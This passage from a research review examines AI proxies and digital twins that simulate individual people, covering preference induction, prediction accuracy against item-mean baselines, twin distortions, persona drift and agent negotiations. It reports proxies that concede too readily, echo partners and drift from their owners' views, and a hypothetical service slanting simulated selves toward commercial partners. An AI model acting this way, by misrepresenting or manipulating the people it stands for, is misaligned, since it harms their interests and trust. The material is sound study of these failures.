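People who met one future self tended to move towards its choice, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The other two results are stronger, though the comparison for the third option is unfair because nobody suggested a third option to the control group. A written sentence proposing the bioengineering job might have worked as well as the avatar.

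The software wrote every future life to show how that choice could turn out well, so each self in effect promoted its option. Meeting two of them made people more likely to change their minds, but it isn't clear that this helped them find out what they wanted. No group's feelings of conflict about the decision fell more than the control group's. Participants who changed their minds also reported weaker intentions to follow through than those who didn't. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked about the decision only once afterwards and didn't track what people went on to do.

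LoveSims, presented in 2025, applies the idea to romantic compatibility. Yue and colleagues cite it, along with ConflictLens, a system for resolving conflicts, as evidence that simulated agents can help people reflect. This is a more modest achievement than helping people discover a preference, though it may still be worthwhile. In their own work on couples, they suggest that partners could use simulated crises to rehearse difficult moments, but no couples took part in the simulations while they ran.

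### Telling revealing from inducing

Suppose Ruth has no view on parrots, reads a simulated breakfast scene and then says she would like to live with a parrot. She may have recognised a liking she already had, or learned something about parrots that makes them attractive given what she already wanted. The scene may also have talked her into it, or her answer may have changed for no reason connected to the scene. In the life-story survey described earlier, respondents who faced the same pair again after four weeks made the same choice only 74% of the time. A study therefore needs one group that answers twice without reading anything, and another that is asked a plain question about parrots between the two answers.

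Another group should read a simulation of someone else. If Ruth's answer changes as much after she reads a stranger's proxy talking to the parrot's owner as it does after she reads her own, then basing the proxy on her made no difference. The scene might still be useful, but the service could show everyone the same one and wouldn't need Ruth's private messages to write it.

To measure persuasion, researchers could write two scenes and choose at random which one each participant reads. In one, Ruth's twin enjoys the bird's company, and in the other the twin finds it unbearable. Both scenes have to give the same facts about the bird, because otherwise people might reasonably respond to different information. Suppose 70% of participants would accept a parrot after the pleasant scene and 40% after the unpleasant one. Leaving sampling error aside, at least 30% of people would have answered differently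 if they had read the other scene, so for them the simulation has not uncovered a settled preference.

Participants could also read both scenes in random order. If they are discovering a preference they already had, the order should make little difference to their answers. If those who read the pleasant scene last accept the parrot much more often, the scenes are producing some of the answers. The participants who met two future selves chose the order themselves, so that experiment can't provide this comparison.

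A month later, the researchers should ask everyone again, without showing them the transcripts. They should ask for both a choice and a price, since the two can imply different preferences. A preference that has disappeared by then was probably a passing reaction. One that lasts could still have come from the simulation, so the retest is only useful together with the opposed scenes.

These studies would need more people than the existing ones had. About 40 participants per group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as 70% against 40%, but detecting a difference like option A's, 18% against 8%, would take about 170. The results would describe people in general rather than Ruth in particular, because she can't read the scenes for the first time in both orders. A service could run the tests on many users and then tell her how often the slant of a scene changes people's answers.

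### When a constructed preference is the person's own

This may seem too strict a standard for what counts as a preference. People acquire many of their tastes from friends, books and accidents, and few would call a love of opera fake because it began with tickets from an aunt. If Ruth reads the scenes, thinks about them and decides that she would like to live with a parrot, the preference is hers even if she didn't have it before.

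Slovic is sympathetic to this view. He quotes an earlier article he co-wrote on how to survey people about the value of the environment. It argues that survey designers should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". On this view, people can reasonably end up with different preferences, as long as they have thought carefully about their reasons.

It is hard to decide what counts as endorsement. The student who put a higher price on the long shot than on the bet he kept choosing was satisfied with all his answers, and Ruth may be just as easily satisfied when she clicks "Yes, that's me" under a transcript. Her endorsement would mean more if she had also read the opposing scene, knew that a model had invented both, could give her own reasons, and still agreed a month later.

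Endorsement also doesn't make the original claim true. A service that tells Ruth "we found that you like parrots" is claiming that she already liked them. If her liking began with the scene, it would be more honest to record that she decided in favour of parrots after reading two simulated breakfasts. Anyone who read her card later would then know how the preference arose and could ask her again.

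Whoever writes the scenes has some power over the result. Poonsiriwong and colleagues imagine a careers service that makes users' simulated future selves most vivid when they hold jobs with its commercial partners. Users would hear the advice in their own voice and might never suspect the bias. Slovic reports a related argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean about doctors. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor can't just supply facts and leave the decision to them. MacLean thinks doctors should accept that they help shape the preference and take care not to dominate it. A flatmate service that earns a fee when Ruth accepts the parrot's owner has a reason to push her towards accepting.

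## How closely does a proxy match the individual it stands for?

Ruth is more likely to accept a recommendation if she believes that her proxy answers as she would. Published figures on how closely proxies match their owners seem to conflict. The interview agents that Park and colleagues built matched 72.8% of their owners' answers to the social survey when they also had their owners' answers to other survey questions. The owners themselves matched 79.5% of their own answers on a retest, so the agents did about 92% as well. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that twins' answers correlate with their owners' at only about 0.20, even when each twin has more than 500 of its owner's earlier answers.

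Both results can be right, because the two teams scored their twins differently and asked them different kinds of questions.

### Accuracy and correlation

Peng and colleagues' twins come from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Database Report*. Its 2,058 American participants each spent almost two and a half hours answering questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. In a final session they answered 88 of the questions again, which shows how consistent people's answers are.

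Peng and colleagues invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions. The researchers scored accuracy by how close the two answers were. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.833. For each of 164 outcomes, the researchers also calculated the correlation, across people, between the twins' answers and the people's own.

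| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (model only) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the twins hundreds of extra answers raised the correlation but made no detectable difference to accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both people, so each is off by one. Twins that also have the extra answers might answer 3 and 5, which are still off by one but put the two people in the right order, and this raises the correlation.

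The correlation also depends on whether researchers calculate it across one person's answers or across people. If they correlate one person's answers to 50 questions with the twin's, the result can be high simply because nearly everyone gives high answers to some of the questions. Correlating answers to a single question across people measures only how well the twins distinguish one person from another. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both for other models on Twin-2K-500. Correlations across a person's answers were medium to large. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce.

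### Four parts of an answer

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out how much of a person's answer a twin could hope to predict. They treat each answer as a sum:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

Suppose Ruth rates from 0 to 100 how much various habits would bother her:

| Habit | Item mean | Person signal | Person-by-item signal | Noise | Ruth's answer |
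|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving dirty dishes | 70 | −10 | −5 | +5 | 60 |
| Borrowing food | 50 | −10 | +5 | −5 | 40 |
| Playing the radio at breakfast | 30 | −10 | +60 | +5 | 85 |

Ruth's person signal is −10 because her answers over a long questionnaire average 10 points below other people's. If she filled it in again next month, only the noise would change.

A proxy that always gave the item mean would be off by 10, 10 and 55 points. Its average accuracy would be 75 out of 100, even though it contained no information about Ruth. A proxy that also accounted for her general tendency would answer 60, 40 and 20, which is exactly right about the dishes and the food but further off about the radio than the first proxy.

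To measure the parts in real data, researchers need people who have answered the same questions twice. Ahn and colleagues used 49 questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered about four weeks apart. They subtracted the item mean from every answer and compared what was left, the deviations, on the two occasions. Whatever repeats is stable and the rest is noise. They then split the variance of the deviations (their average squared size) as follows:

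| Part of the deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% |
| Person signal | 6.4% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%. A program that predicted them perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.78 (the square root of 0.612) with people's answers. So people's inconsistency explains only a small part of why twins score around 0.20.

These shares depend on the questions. Most of the repeated questions came from classic experiments on judgement, which ask people to rate risks, for example, or to guess how many others support a policy. Answers to a questionnaire about flatmates might be more or less noisy.

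### What the twins recover

The twins that Toubia and colleagues built from these participants' records recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, rather than 100%, because those answers also contain noise.

Ahn and colleagues then compared twins with the other participants' mean response to each item in four datasets. In the table, accuracy is out of 100, and the last column shows the share of variance in deviations that the twins explain.

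| Dataset | Twins' accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 210 social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean did better every time. Ahn and colleagues call this pattern item-mean surrogacy, meaning that the model's answers follow the average for each question but barely follow the individual. The 4.4% that twins do explain is real, because it fell to almost nothing in all 10,000 attempts when the researchers gave each person in the 19 studies somebody else's predictions.

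This also explains why two studies of the same twins reached opposite conclusions. Toubia and colleagues divided the twins' accuracy by the accuracy people achieve when they answer the same questions again, and the result looked encouraging. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that score and got 89.0% for the twins and 92.6% for the item mean. Of the 52 empirical papers Ahn and colleagues reviewed, only six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported the item mean as a baseline.

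The baseline has an advantage because it uses other people's answers to the same question. A new question has no such answers, so a model's guess at the average may be the best available. In the 19 studies, these guesses correlated with the true averages at 0.77. A company testing an advert might be satisfied with an estimate of the average, but it may not help Ruth, who already assumes that most people don't mind a radio.

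### Richer cards, newer models and more training

More information about the person helps, but only to a limited extent. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1% of the variance in deviations with no information about the person, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with all the available information. Ahn and colleagues also scored results from GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini, and none of them beat 4.4%, though newer models have come out since.

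A proxy's accuracy also depends on the form of the information it's given. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) compared prompts containing people's original questions and answers with prompts containing a summary. When the models had all the available answers, the originals gave higher accuracy for all three models tested. One woman had chosen "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, for a statement about getting annoyed when others take her attention away. The summary recorded only that she doesn't get annoyed, which lost the strength of her answer. In Park and colleagues' study, though, replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of each interview instead lowered it to 67.1%.

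Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a particular kind of data, has had mixed results. Both fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined recovered less of the person-by-item signal than the originals did. In the 19 studies, fine-tuning made the twins' answers almost as varied as people's (93% of the human spread, up from 63%), but the person-by-item signal they recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points of the variance, meaning the differences between twins matched their owners less well. In the 210 experiments, one fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in studies it had trained on and 0.7% in new ones.

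Park and colleagues had more success by training an open-weight model on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions later used to test it. Its accuracy on new people rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, the highest in their study. With the same training but only demographic information, its accuracy was 62.2%.

A much simpler method can also learn from other people's answers. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, which predicts an answer as a weighted sum of the entries in a person's record and keeps the weights small to avoid fitting chance patterns. It explained 15.4% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.3% for the twins, and 9.0% in the 19 studies, compared with 4.4%. The comparison isn't equal because the regression, unlike the twins, learned from other participants' answers to each question, but it shows that the records contain more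 information about individuals than the twins used. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' study, a method based on decision trees matched 72.6% of answers, practically the same as the best agents without fine-tuning.

A flatmate service could act on this by asking a thousand users how they feel about breakfast radios and fitting a formula that predicts their answers from the rest of their cards. It could then apply the formula to Ruth, who was never asked. The formula would probably predict her answer better than a twin would, but the service would have to think of the question first.

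### Why hidden preferences fall into the gap

Anyone can estimate the item mean by asking strangers, and Ruth's general tendency shows in whatever she answers. Her dislike of the radio is hard to predict because most people don't mind a radio and Ruth is easygoing, so both suggest that she wouldn't mind it. A service that promises to find what she hasn't told anyone is mostly promising to find the person-by-item signal, and the twins recovered a tenth of that signal.

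The 58% that people's earlier answers recover doesn't solve this problem, because if Ruth had already answered the question, her preference wouldn't be hidden. The figure does show how much a proxy gains by asking her once instead of guessing.

The twins did better on policy questions. On ten questions about whether participants supported particular policies, they recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of variance that were person-by-item signal, or about a quarter. On 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered 0.4 of 49.7 points, less than 1%. The signal was about as large in both sets, so participants' views on the other questions were about as stable as their views on policy.

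The likely reason is that the records included party, ideology and religion, which are relevant to policies, but Ahn and colleagues can't rule out that the model uses its information better on these questions. Zhang and Ma's results also suggest that relevance matters. When their twins predicted answers to a personality test, the few traits most closely related to the test worked almost as well as the entire record.

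A twin may therefore be better suited to predicting how its owner would vote on a bill, as Hidalgo proposes, than to choosing a flatmate. But the evidence is mixed even for political predictions. Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political outcomes than on others, and in the election survey the average answer to each question was still a better predictor than the model, though that model was the much older GPT-3.

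### Results that favour twins

Choosing the most common answer to every question would have matched 59.3% of people's answers. Park and colleagues' agents did better, though those given only demographics matched just 60.4%. Agents given both the interview and the other survey answers closed about two thirds of the gap between that 59.3% and the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Their predictions of personality test scores had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual scores, compared with 0.73 for agents given only demographics. People's own scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.95.

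Part of the explanation is that the agents' interviews cover the same topics as the survey, including work, religion, family and politics. Although the researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interviews, they estimate that the interviews give the answer to about one question in ten and enough to infer it for about four in ten. Someone who mentions studying full time, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues instead tested twins on new studies, using records that were not collected with those studies in mind. Park and colleagues also used a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, so the questions may not explain the whole difference.

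Their agents were not as successful at predicting decisions about money. Participants played five economic games for real payments, deciding how much to share with or entrust to someone else. None of the agents without fine-tuning predicted these choices better than simply guessing the average choice, and giving them interviews and surveys did not help. A proxy bargaining over Ruth's rent would make decisions more like these than like survey answers.

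The German study by Kinzinger and Hartmann is the strongest evidence that twins can reproduce differences between people. They used the Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. For each of 500 people, they gave models up to 766 of the person's answers and tested them on 183 other answers. The best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the figure from the 19 studies, which was calculated in much the same way. The highest accuracy, from a different model, was 78.8%.

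The twins did more than repeat what most people say. One model scored 65–66% without any information about the people and 76.2% with the full record. Moving from demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 points on hard questions, where people often gave something other than the obvious answer, and by 2.2 points on easy ones.

But Kinzinger and Hartmann drew the test questions at random from the same survey that supplied the records. About two thirds concerned migration, housing, work or income, where one fact often implies another. If someone reports paying rent, a model can guess that they have no mortgage. Only about seven of the 183 questions were about attitudes, values or personality. The high correlation therefore shows that models can fill in missing facts about a person's life, but not how well they would predict an unusual dislike of radios. Kinzinger and Hartmann also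 did not compare the models' predictions with the item mean or a regression.

### How twins distort people

Peng and colleagues describe five ways in which their twins differ from people. The first is that the twins are too alike, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A twin's answers were also closer to those of a model with no information about the person (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own answers (0.252). This comparison makes the twins look a little less accurate than they are, because people's answers contain noise that no twin could match.

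The second distortion is stereotyping. The twins' answers were closer to those of twins given only demographic facts (0.132 away) than to any other answers they were compared with. Suppose Ruth votes for a left-wing party but opposes rent control. If her twin relies on her party, it will probably support rent control, and so will the twins of the party's other voters. Researchers call this flattening a group, because the disagreements within it disappear.

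Park and colleagues measured flattening directly. In their human sample, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26. With agents that had only demographics, it was 0.57, so ideology predicted the agents' attitudes much better than it predicted real people's. Adding interviews and surveys lowered the correlation to 0.38. These richer agents also matched the people they stood for more often than they matched a model with no information (73% compared with 64%), and slightly more often than they matched agents built from demographics. Rich material can therefore reverse the first two distortions on some questions, though the agents were still too uniform overall.

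Proxies can flatten individuals without exaggerating the differences between groups. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) asked 37 models to answer a workplace survey as particular Lithuanian employees. When they changed only the role in an employee's profile, between manager and non-manager, the answers shifted by about as much as real managers and non-managers differ. Yet each simulated employee used a narrower range of answers than a real one. They also built a purely statistical simulation from other employees' answers, which resembled the real data as closely as the best language model did.

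The third distortion Peng and colleagues found is that twins represent some groups better than others. Their twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found a gap of 7.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted political groups when they used demographic agents. With agents based on interviews and surveys, the gap shrank to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered the survey themselves, so the model does not cause all of the difference between groups.

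The fourth is a slant in the twins' opinions. Their answers showed more trust in other people than their owners' answers did, more acceptance of hiring algorithms, and less objection to targeted advertising as intrusive. Park and colleagues found almost no political bias to the left or right in their agents, but that test wouldn't detect a bias in favour of technology. Peng and colleagues also found that twins did worse on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. If Ruth's twin gives the socially acceptable answer, it will hide her loneliness just as she does.

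Last, the twins were too rational and too well informed. In Zhang and Ma's tests, participants had to estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number, which normally pulls people's guesses towards it. One model gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95% of cases. In a question about a vaccine that carries some risk, about 45% of people typically refuse it, but the five models with reported figures refused it 0.2% to 9.4% of the time. In Park and colleagues' economic games, more information about the person did not reduce this distortion.

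### Passing for a particular person

All these studies compare answers on questionnaires. A proxy in a conversation also has to sound like its owner, and people who know the owner may be good judges of that. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) developed the Personal Imitation Game to test this. A judge chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, someone the judge knows and an impersonator, then says which is which. When all the players were human, judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, about what they would get by guessing.

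The researchers then built an impersonator of the lead author from 434,085 messages sent and received over more than ten years, a personality test, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. Before each reply, software searched the messages for passages similar to the current chat and added them to the prompt. The impersonator ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. Twenty of the lead author's friends and colleagues took part without being told that one player was an AI.

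In ten rounds, the AI played against a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and judges chose the AI seven times. In 20 rounds against the author himself, judges chose the author 13 times. Neither result is distinguishable from guessing, so they don't show that the AI imitates the author better than his friends do, or that he is more convincing than the AI. The study also covers only one person. Still, the AI did respectably, given that the judges had known the author for two to 13 years.

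Judges who caught the AI often noticed that it overdid the author's style, using too many emojis and repeating the same greeting. It was also too agreeable. One judge insulted it and got no reaction, although the author "would've pushed back". The instruction in the prompt to stay on topic may partly explain this. In a conversation about a flat, the same fault would make Ruth's proxy accept terms that she would argue about.

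The game provides little evidence about preferences. The players discussed invented emergencies, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. In the all-human rounds, people relied mostly on word choice, typing habits and signs of being organised or outgoing, and rarely on values or preferences. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which fine-tuning was better at reproducing someone's chat style, while looking up their old messages worked better for opinions and preferences. Ruth's proxy might convince her friends that they were talking to her and still get her preferences wrong, for example by agreeing to a radio at breakfast.

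## What happens to a person's views when their proxy argues with others?

Suppose Ruth's proxy starts a conversation firmly against a radio at breakfast. The candidate's proxy replies that he only listens to the headlines, and six messages later her proxy accepts fifteen minutes a day. The concession may reflect the model rather than Ruth, because language models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. It could also come from an instruction in the prompt to be cooperative, which Ruth may never have seen. Someone reading the transcript might mistake it for a sign that Ruth doesn't mind the radio much.

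### Agents that rarely disagree

*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (Mooney, Woldense and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents with opposite views disagree when they talk. The researchers created agents from short descriptions of invented Americans and chose nine topics, ranging from taxes to whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi. Before any conversation, each agent rated a statement on the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others change its mind. The researchers then paired agents to talk, and another model scored how much they agreed by the end, also from 1 to 5.

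Agreement fell as the agents' ratings moved apart. But when one agent answered 1 and the other 5, their average agreement was still 3.5 to 3.7, above the midpoint of the scale. Fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Mooney and colleagues argue that opposed agents should disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree, which would give an average of about 1.8. That is probably too much to expect, since strangers are often polite about their differences. The study had no human conversations for comparison.

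Oddly, two agents who both strongly disliked something scored 0.62 points lower on agreement than two who both strongly liked it, and about the same as a pair who rated it 2 and 5. If Ruth and a candidate both hate morning radio, their proxies may therefore seem to get on less well than two proxies whose owners love it, even though Ruth and the candidate match just as well.

The agents' answers about openness didn't help explain who gave way. Among fully opposed pairs, only 6 of 28 combinations of openness scores led to more agreement than a pair of completely stubborn agents reached. These figures come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The study covered seven small open-weight models, all now old, and all seven failed the tests on disagreement and on shared dislikes.

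Newer models also agree quickly. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents, each representing an invented American, drafted rules for swarms of AI agents that work with little human direction. Discussions could last 5 to 20 rounds, but all of them ended after the fifth because the agents had already agreed. Some of this agreement was probably genuine, because many of the simulated people wanted the same things. They found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, and in the policy of a group where nobody represented them 69% of the time.

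When agents change position during a debate, they may drift towards the model's own leanings. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which agents with assigned political positions did this. If Ruth's views differ from the model's, her proxy may be more likely to give them up.

### What gives a proxy influence

To study real disagreement, Anthis and colleagues switched to a task where one person's gain is another's loss. Five agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data.

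Each agent first interviewed the simulated person it represented. The agents then discussed the budget in rounds, with one message each per round, and a separate "Policy Writer" agent revised a draft after every round. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how similar the final budget was to the one its person had wanted beforehand. Suppose someone wants the first budget below and the group settles on the second:

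| | Consent | Limits | Less data | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's budget | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| The group's budget | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Difference | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The differences add up to 40. This total counts every misplaced point twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra, so the measure subtracts half of it from 100. The similarity is 100 − 20 = 80. Identical budgets score 100, and budgets with no funding in common score 0.

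The main experiment had 5,947 discussions between agents running on models from five companies. The researchers randomly varied six things: the length of an agent's messages, how cooperative it was, how analytically it argued, whether it demanded particular percentages, when it spoke and which model it ran on. All except analytical style affected how much influence the agent had. Claude Opus 5 had more influence than each of the other four models and Mistral Large had less, so a person's influence depended partly on which company's model represented them. The same problem arises when proxies bargain.

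A repeat with 6,000 discussions and only Google's Gemini models found the same pattern and shows the size of the effects:

| Change to the agent | Change in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative, on a scale from 1 to 10 | +0.34 |
| Stating the person's preferred percentages | +2.45 |
| Demanding exaggerated percentages | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later in each round | +0.44 |
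| More analytical arguments | None detectable |

In the main experiment, stating the true percentages worked better than exaggerating them, but in the repeat, the difference could be due to chance. Speaking late may help because the Policy Writer revises the draft right after the last message.

These effects look small, but so does the effect of having an agent at all. In the Gemini repeat, the final budget's similarity to what a person wanted averaged 75.0 points. The average was 68.8 for groups that discussed the same topic without that person's agent, so having an agent added 6.2 points. If the effects in the table are constant across the range, an agent that writes 100 words per message instead of 10 gains 3.2 points, and one with a cooperativeness score of 1 instead of 10 gains 3.1. Together, these two settings could matter about as much as having an agent.

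The cooperativeness score also makes concessions hard to interpret, because the researchers assigned it at random, regardless of how much the person cared. In the prompt, they told agents with a score of 10 that many of their messages could voice agreement, propose a compromise or openly change position. Agents with a score of 1 were to concede only to an objectively stronger argument. The researchers also told every agent to change its mind when the arguments warranted it, while considering the person's reasons and stubbornness.

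A developer could use the same method to interpret the concession on the radio. Suppose Ruth's proxy gives way on the radio with a cooperativeness score of 9 but not 3, and refuses to live with a smoker at either score. This would suggest that the model, given her card, treats smoking as more important than the radio. It would also show that the concession depends on a setting Ruth didn't choose.

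People who feel strongly may have good reason to want a forceful agent. But if everyone told their agent to write more and concede less, the advantage would probably disappear and the discussions would get longer and less friendly. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they haven't tested whether this makes influence fairer.

### When the owners are real people

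In the same project, 746 Americans took part in a preregistered study, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses in advance. Each participant went through three processes in random order, with a different budget topic each time:

| Process | What happened | Satisfaction (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person discussed the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person, then represented them in the discussion | 6.9 |
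| Single AI | One AI interviewed the person, then wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred taking part themselves, but they preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI. According to the paper's summary, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in perceived fairness could be due to chance.

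The 68% matches the results of a satisfaction questionnaire that people answered after each process. Compared with the single AI, having an agent raised satisfaction by 0.26 standard deviations, which is 68% of the 0.38 gain from taking part. On the other measures of satisfaction, having an agent achieved a smaller share of the gain from taking part. The share was 58% when people compared all three processes at the end (0.33 against 0.57) and 40% in ratings given during the processes (0.08 against 0.20).

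Even in direct discussion, participants talked to AI agents, so the study doesn't show how people would rate a meeting with other people. When asked to imagine such a meeting, participants were evenly split between attending it and sending an agent.

Participants divided the budget themselves before and after each process. Their budgets changed by an average of 15.4 points after direct discussion and 13.9 points after their agent represented them. No group answered twice without a process in between, so some of this change may be inconsistency in people's answers. But the difference between the two averages is unlikely to be due to chance, so taking part in a discussion seems to change people's minds slightly more than being represented by an agent.

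People generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say. This is encouraging, but the agents had few chances to misrepresent anyone. Each sent only three messages, mostly of 5 to 15 words, and they were instructed never to attribute a view to someone who hadn't expressed it. Participants also judged their agent's accuracy after the discussions had changed some of their views. If an agent conceded to an argument that also persuaded its owner, the concession would have looked accurate.

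The agents' accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between being represented by an agent and taking part directly. Some people's comments suggest other reasons: one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and another felt they'd had no agency in the discussion. People with less cooperative agents viewed being represented, relative to taking part themselves, more favourably than average. They may have liked seeing an agent argue for them, even though it had only a short interview to work from.

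A person's views can change during a discussion, so a proxy that never concedes may misrepresent its owner as much as one that concedes too easily. The study compared how much people's views changed in each process, but it doesn't report whether each proxy's concessions matched its owner's changes of mind.

### Drift, and failures from the first turn

A proxy can also lose its owner's views without being argued out of them. In persona drift, the proxy gradually moves away from its persona card as the conversation gets longer. One proposed explanation is that the card influences the model less as other text accumulates. Proxies may also gradually mirror their partners, which Luo and Laban call "echoing" in *SPASM*.

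Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, measured drift in 1,200 conversations between simulated students with ADHD and a friend who asked about their school day. They chose ADHD because clinicians have a standard scale for its symptoms. The student gave 14 replies in each conversation, and four models rated 18 symptoms after every four turns. The researchers compared three ways of keeping the student in character:

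| What the student agent received during the conversation | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| A two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 22–27% |
| The whole persona card again | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the behaviours that had changed | 87% |

None of these methods eliminated drift, even though the models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. There was also no evidence that giving reminders only after drift appeared worked better than giving them on a fixed schedule.

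The 87% figure calls for some caution because the symptom scale that measured success also guided the new instructions. A model wrote those instructions by comparing the student's recent ratings on that scale with the ratings from its first four turns. The method therefore keeps an agent close to how it started, so if Ruth's proxy misrepresented her at the start, the method would preserve the mistake.

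Leins and colleagues left out students with mild symptoms and students with no particular persona, because these barely drift. This suggests that drift mostly affects the traits that set a person apart from the model's usual behaviour. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo et al., 2026) similarly finds that a persona's replies become more like the model's default replies as a dialogue goes on, especially when the dialogue has a goal, as a conversation about whether to share a flat does.

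Drift is also easy to miss. Leins and colleagues review earlier research which found that models can still answer direct questions in character after their behaviour in conversation has changed. Ruth's proxy might accept the radio in a negotiation and then, when a developer asks, correctly say that she hates it.

Training can reduce drift. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to play a patient, a student or a chat partner. The rewards measured whether an agent's lines fit its persona, whether they contradicted its earlier lines and whether its answers to questions stayed consistent. This training cut inconsistency by more than 55%. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates civic deliberation, measured how accurately each turn could be matched to the right speaker. This accuracy changed by an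 average of 0.128 between the early and late parts of a simulation with prompts alone, and by 0.080 after fine-tuning.

Telling agents to argue may make drift worse. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Baltaji and colleagues, which found that instructions encouraging debate made personas less stable. Developers who want proxies to stand up for their owners should therefore test whether telling them to argue helps.

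Proxies can also fail without a long conversation. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested models simulating students with a particular misconception. A faithful simulation should respond differently to feedback that addresses the misconception than to feedback that misses it. The models showed almost no such difference, and responded more to the feedback's superficial form. Letting them first reflect on their wrong answer in a longer exchange didn't help. Reminding a model of its persona card can't fix this, because the behaviour was missing from the start. Ruth's proxy would have the same problem if it gave way whenever a reply looked like a good argument, whether or not the reply addressed her reason for wanting quiet.

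Current models do better when a trait is written clearly on the card. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hid each trait among hundreds of other details about a person, then gave agents everyday tasks that never mentioned it. An agent playing a vegan, for instance, had to choose dishes in a questionnaire, order food on a website and in a desktop app, and discuss dinner with an assistant that kept suggesting fish. The best of the 20 model set-ups, running Gemini 3.8 Flash, kept to the persona in 84.7% of tasks. Depending on the set-up, agents kept to the persona across all four settings in only 38% to 64% of scenarios.

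These results are more encouraging than those for older models, but they concern traits written on the card. An agent can keep rejecting fish because its card says "vegan". If Ruth's card doesn't mention the radio, her proxy has no stated preference to defend when the candidate's proxy offers a compromise.

### Rankings instead of arguments

One way to avoid misleading concessions is to have each proxy submit a ranking instead of negotiating, and let an algorithm make the matches. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared this with free negotiation in small markets where five agents, such as job seekers, sought matches with five others, such as companies. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and each received a list of preferences in its prompt.

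The best-known algorithm is deferred acceptance. For flat-hunters and landlords, it would work like this:

1. Each flat-hunter applies to the landlord at the top of their list.
2. Each landlord provisionally keeps the applicant they like best and rejects the others.
3. Everyone who was rejected applies to the next landlord on their list. A landlord can drop a provisional choice for a better applicant.
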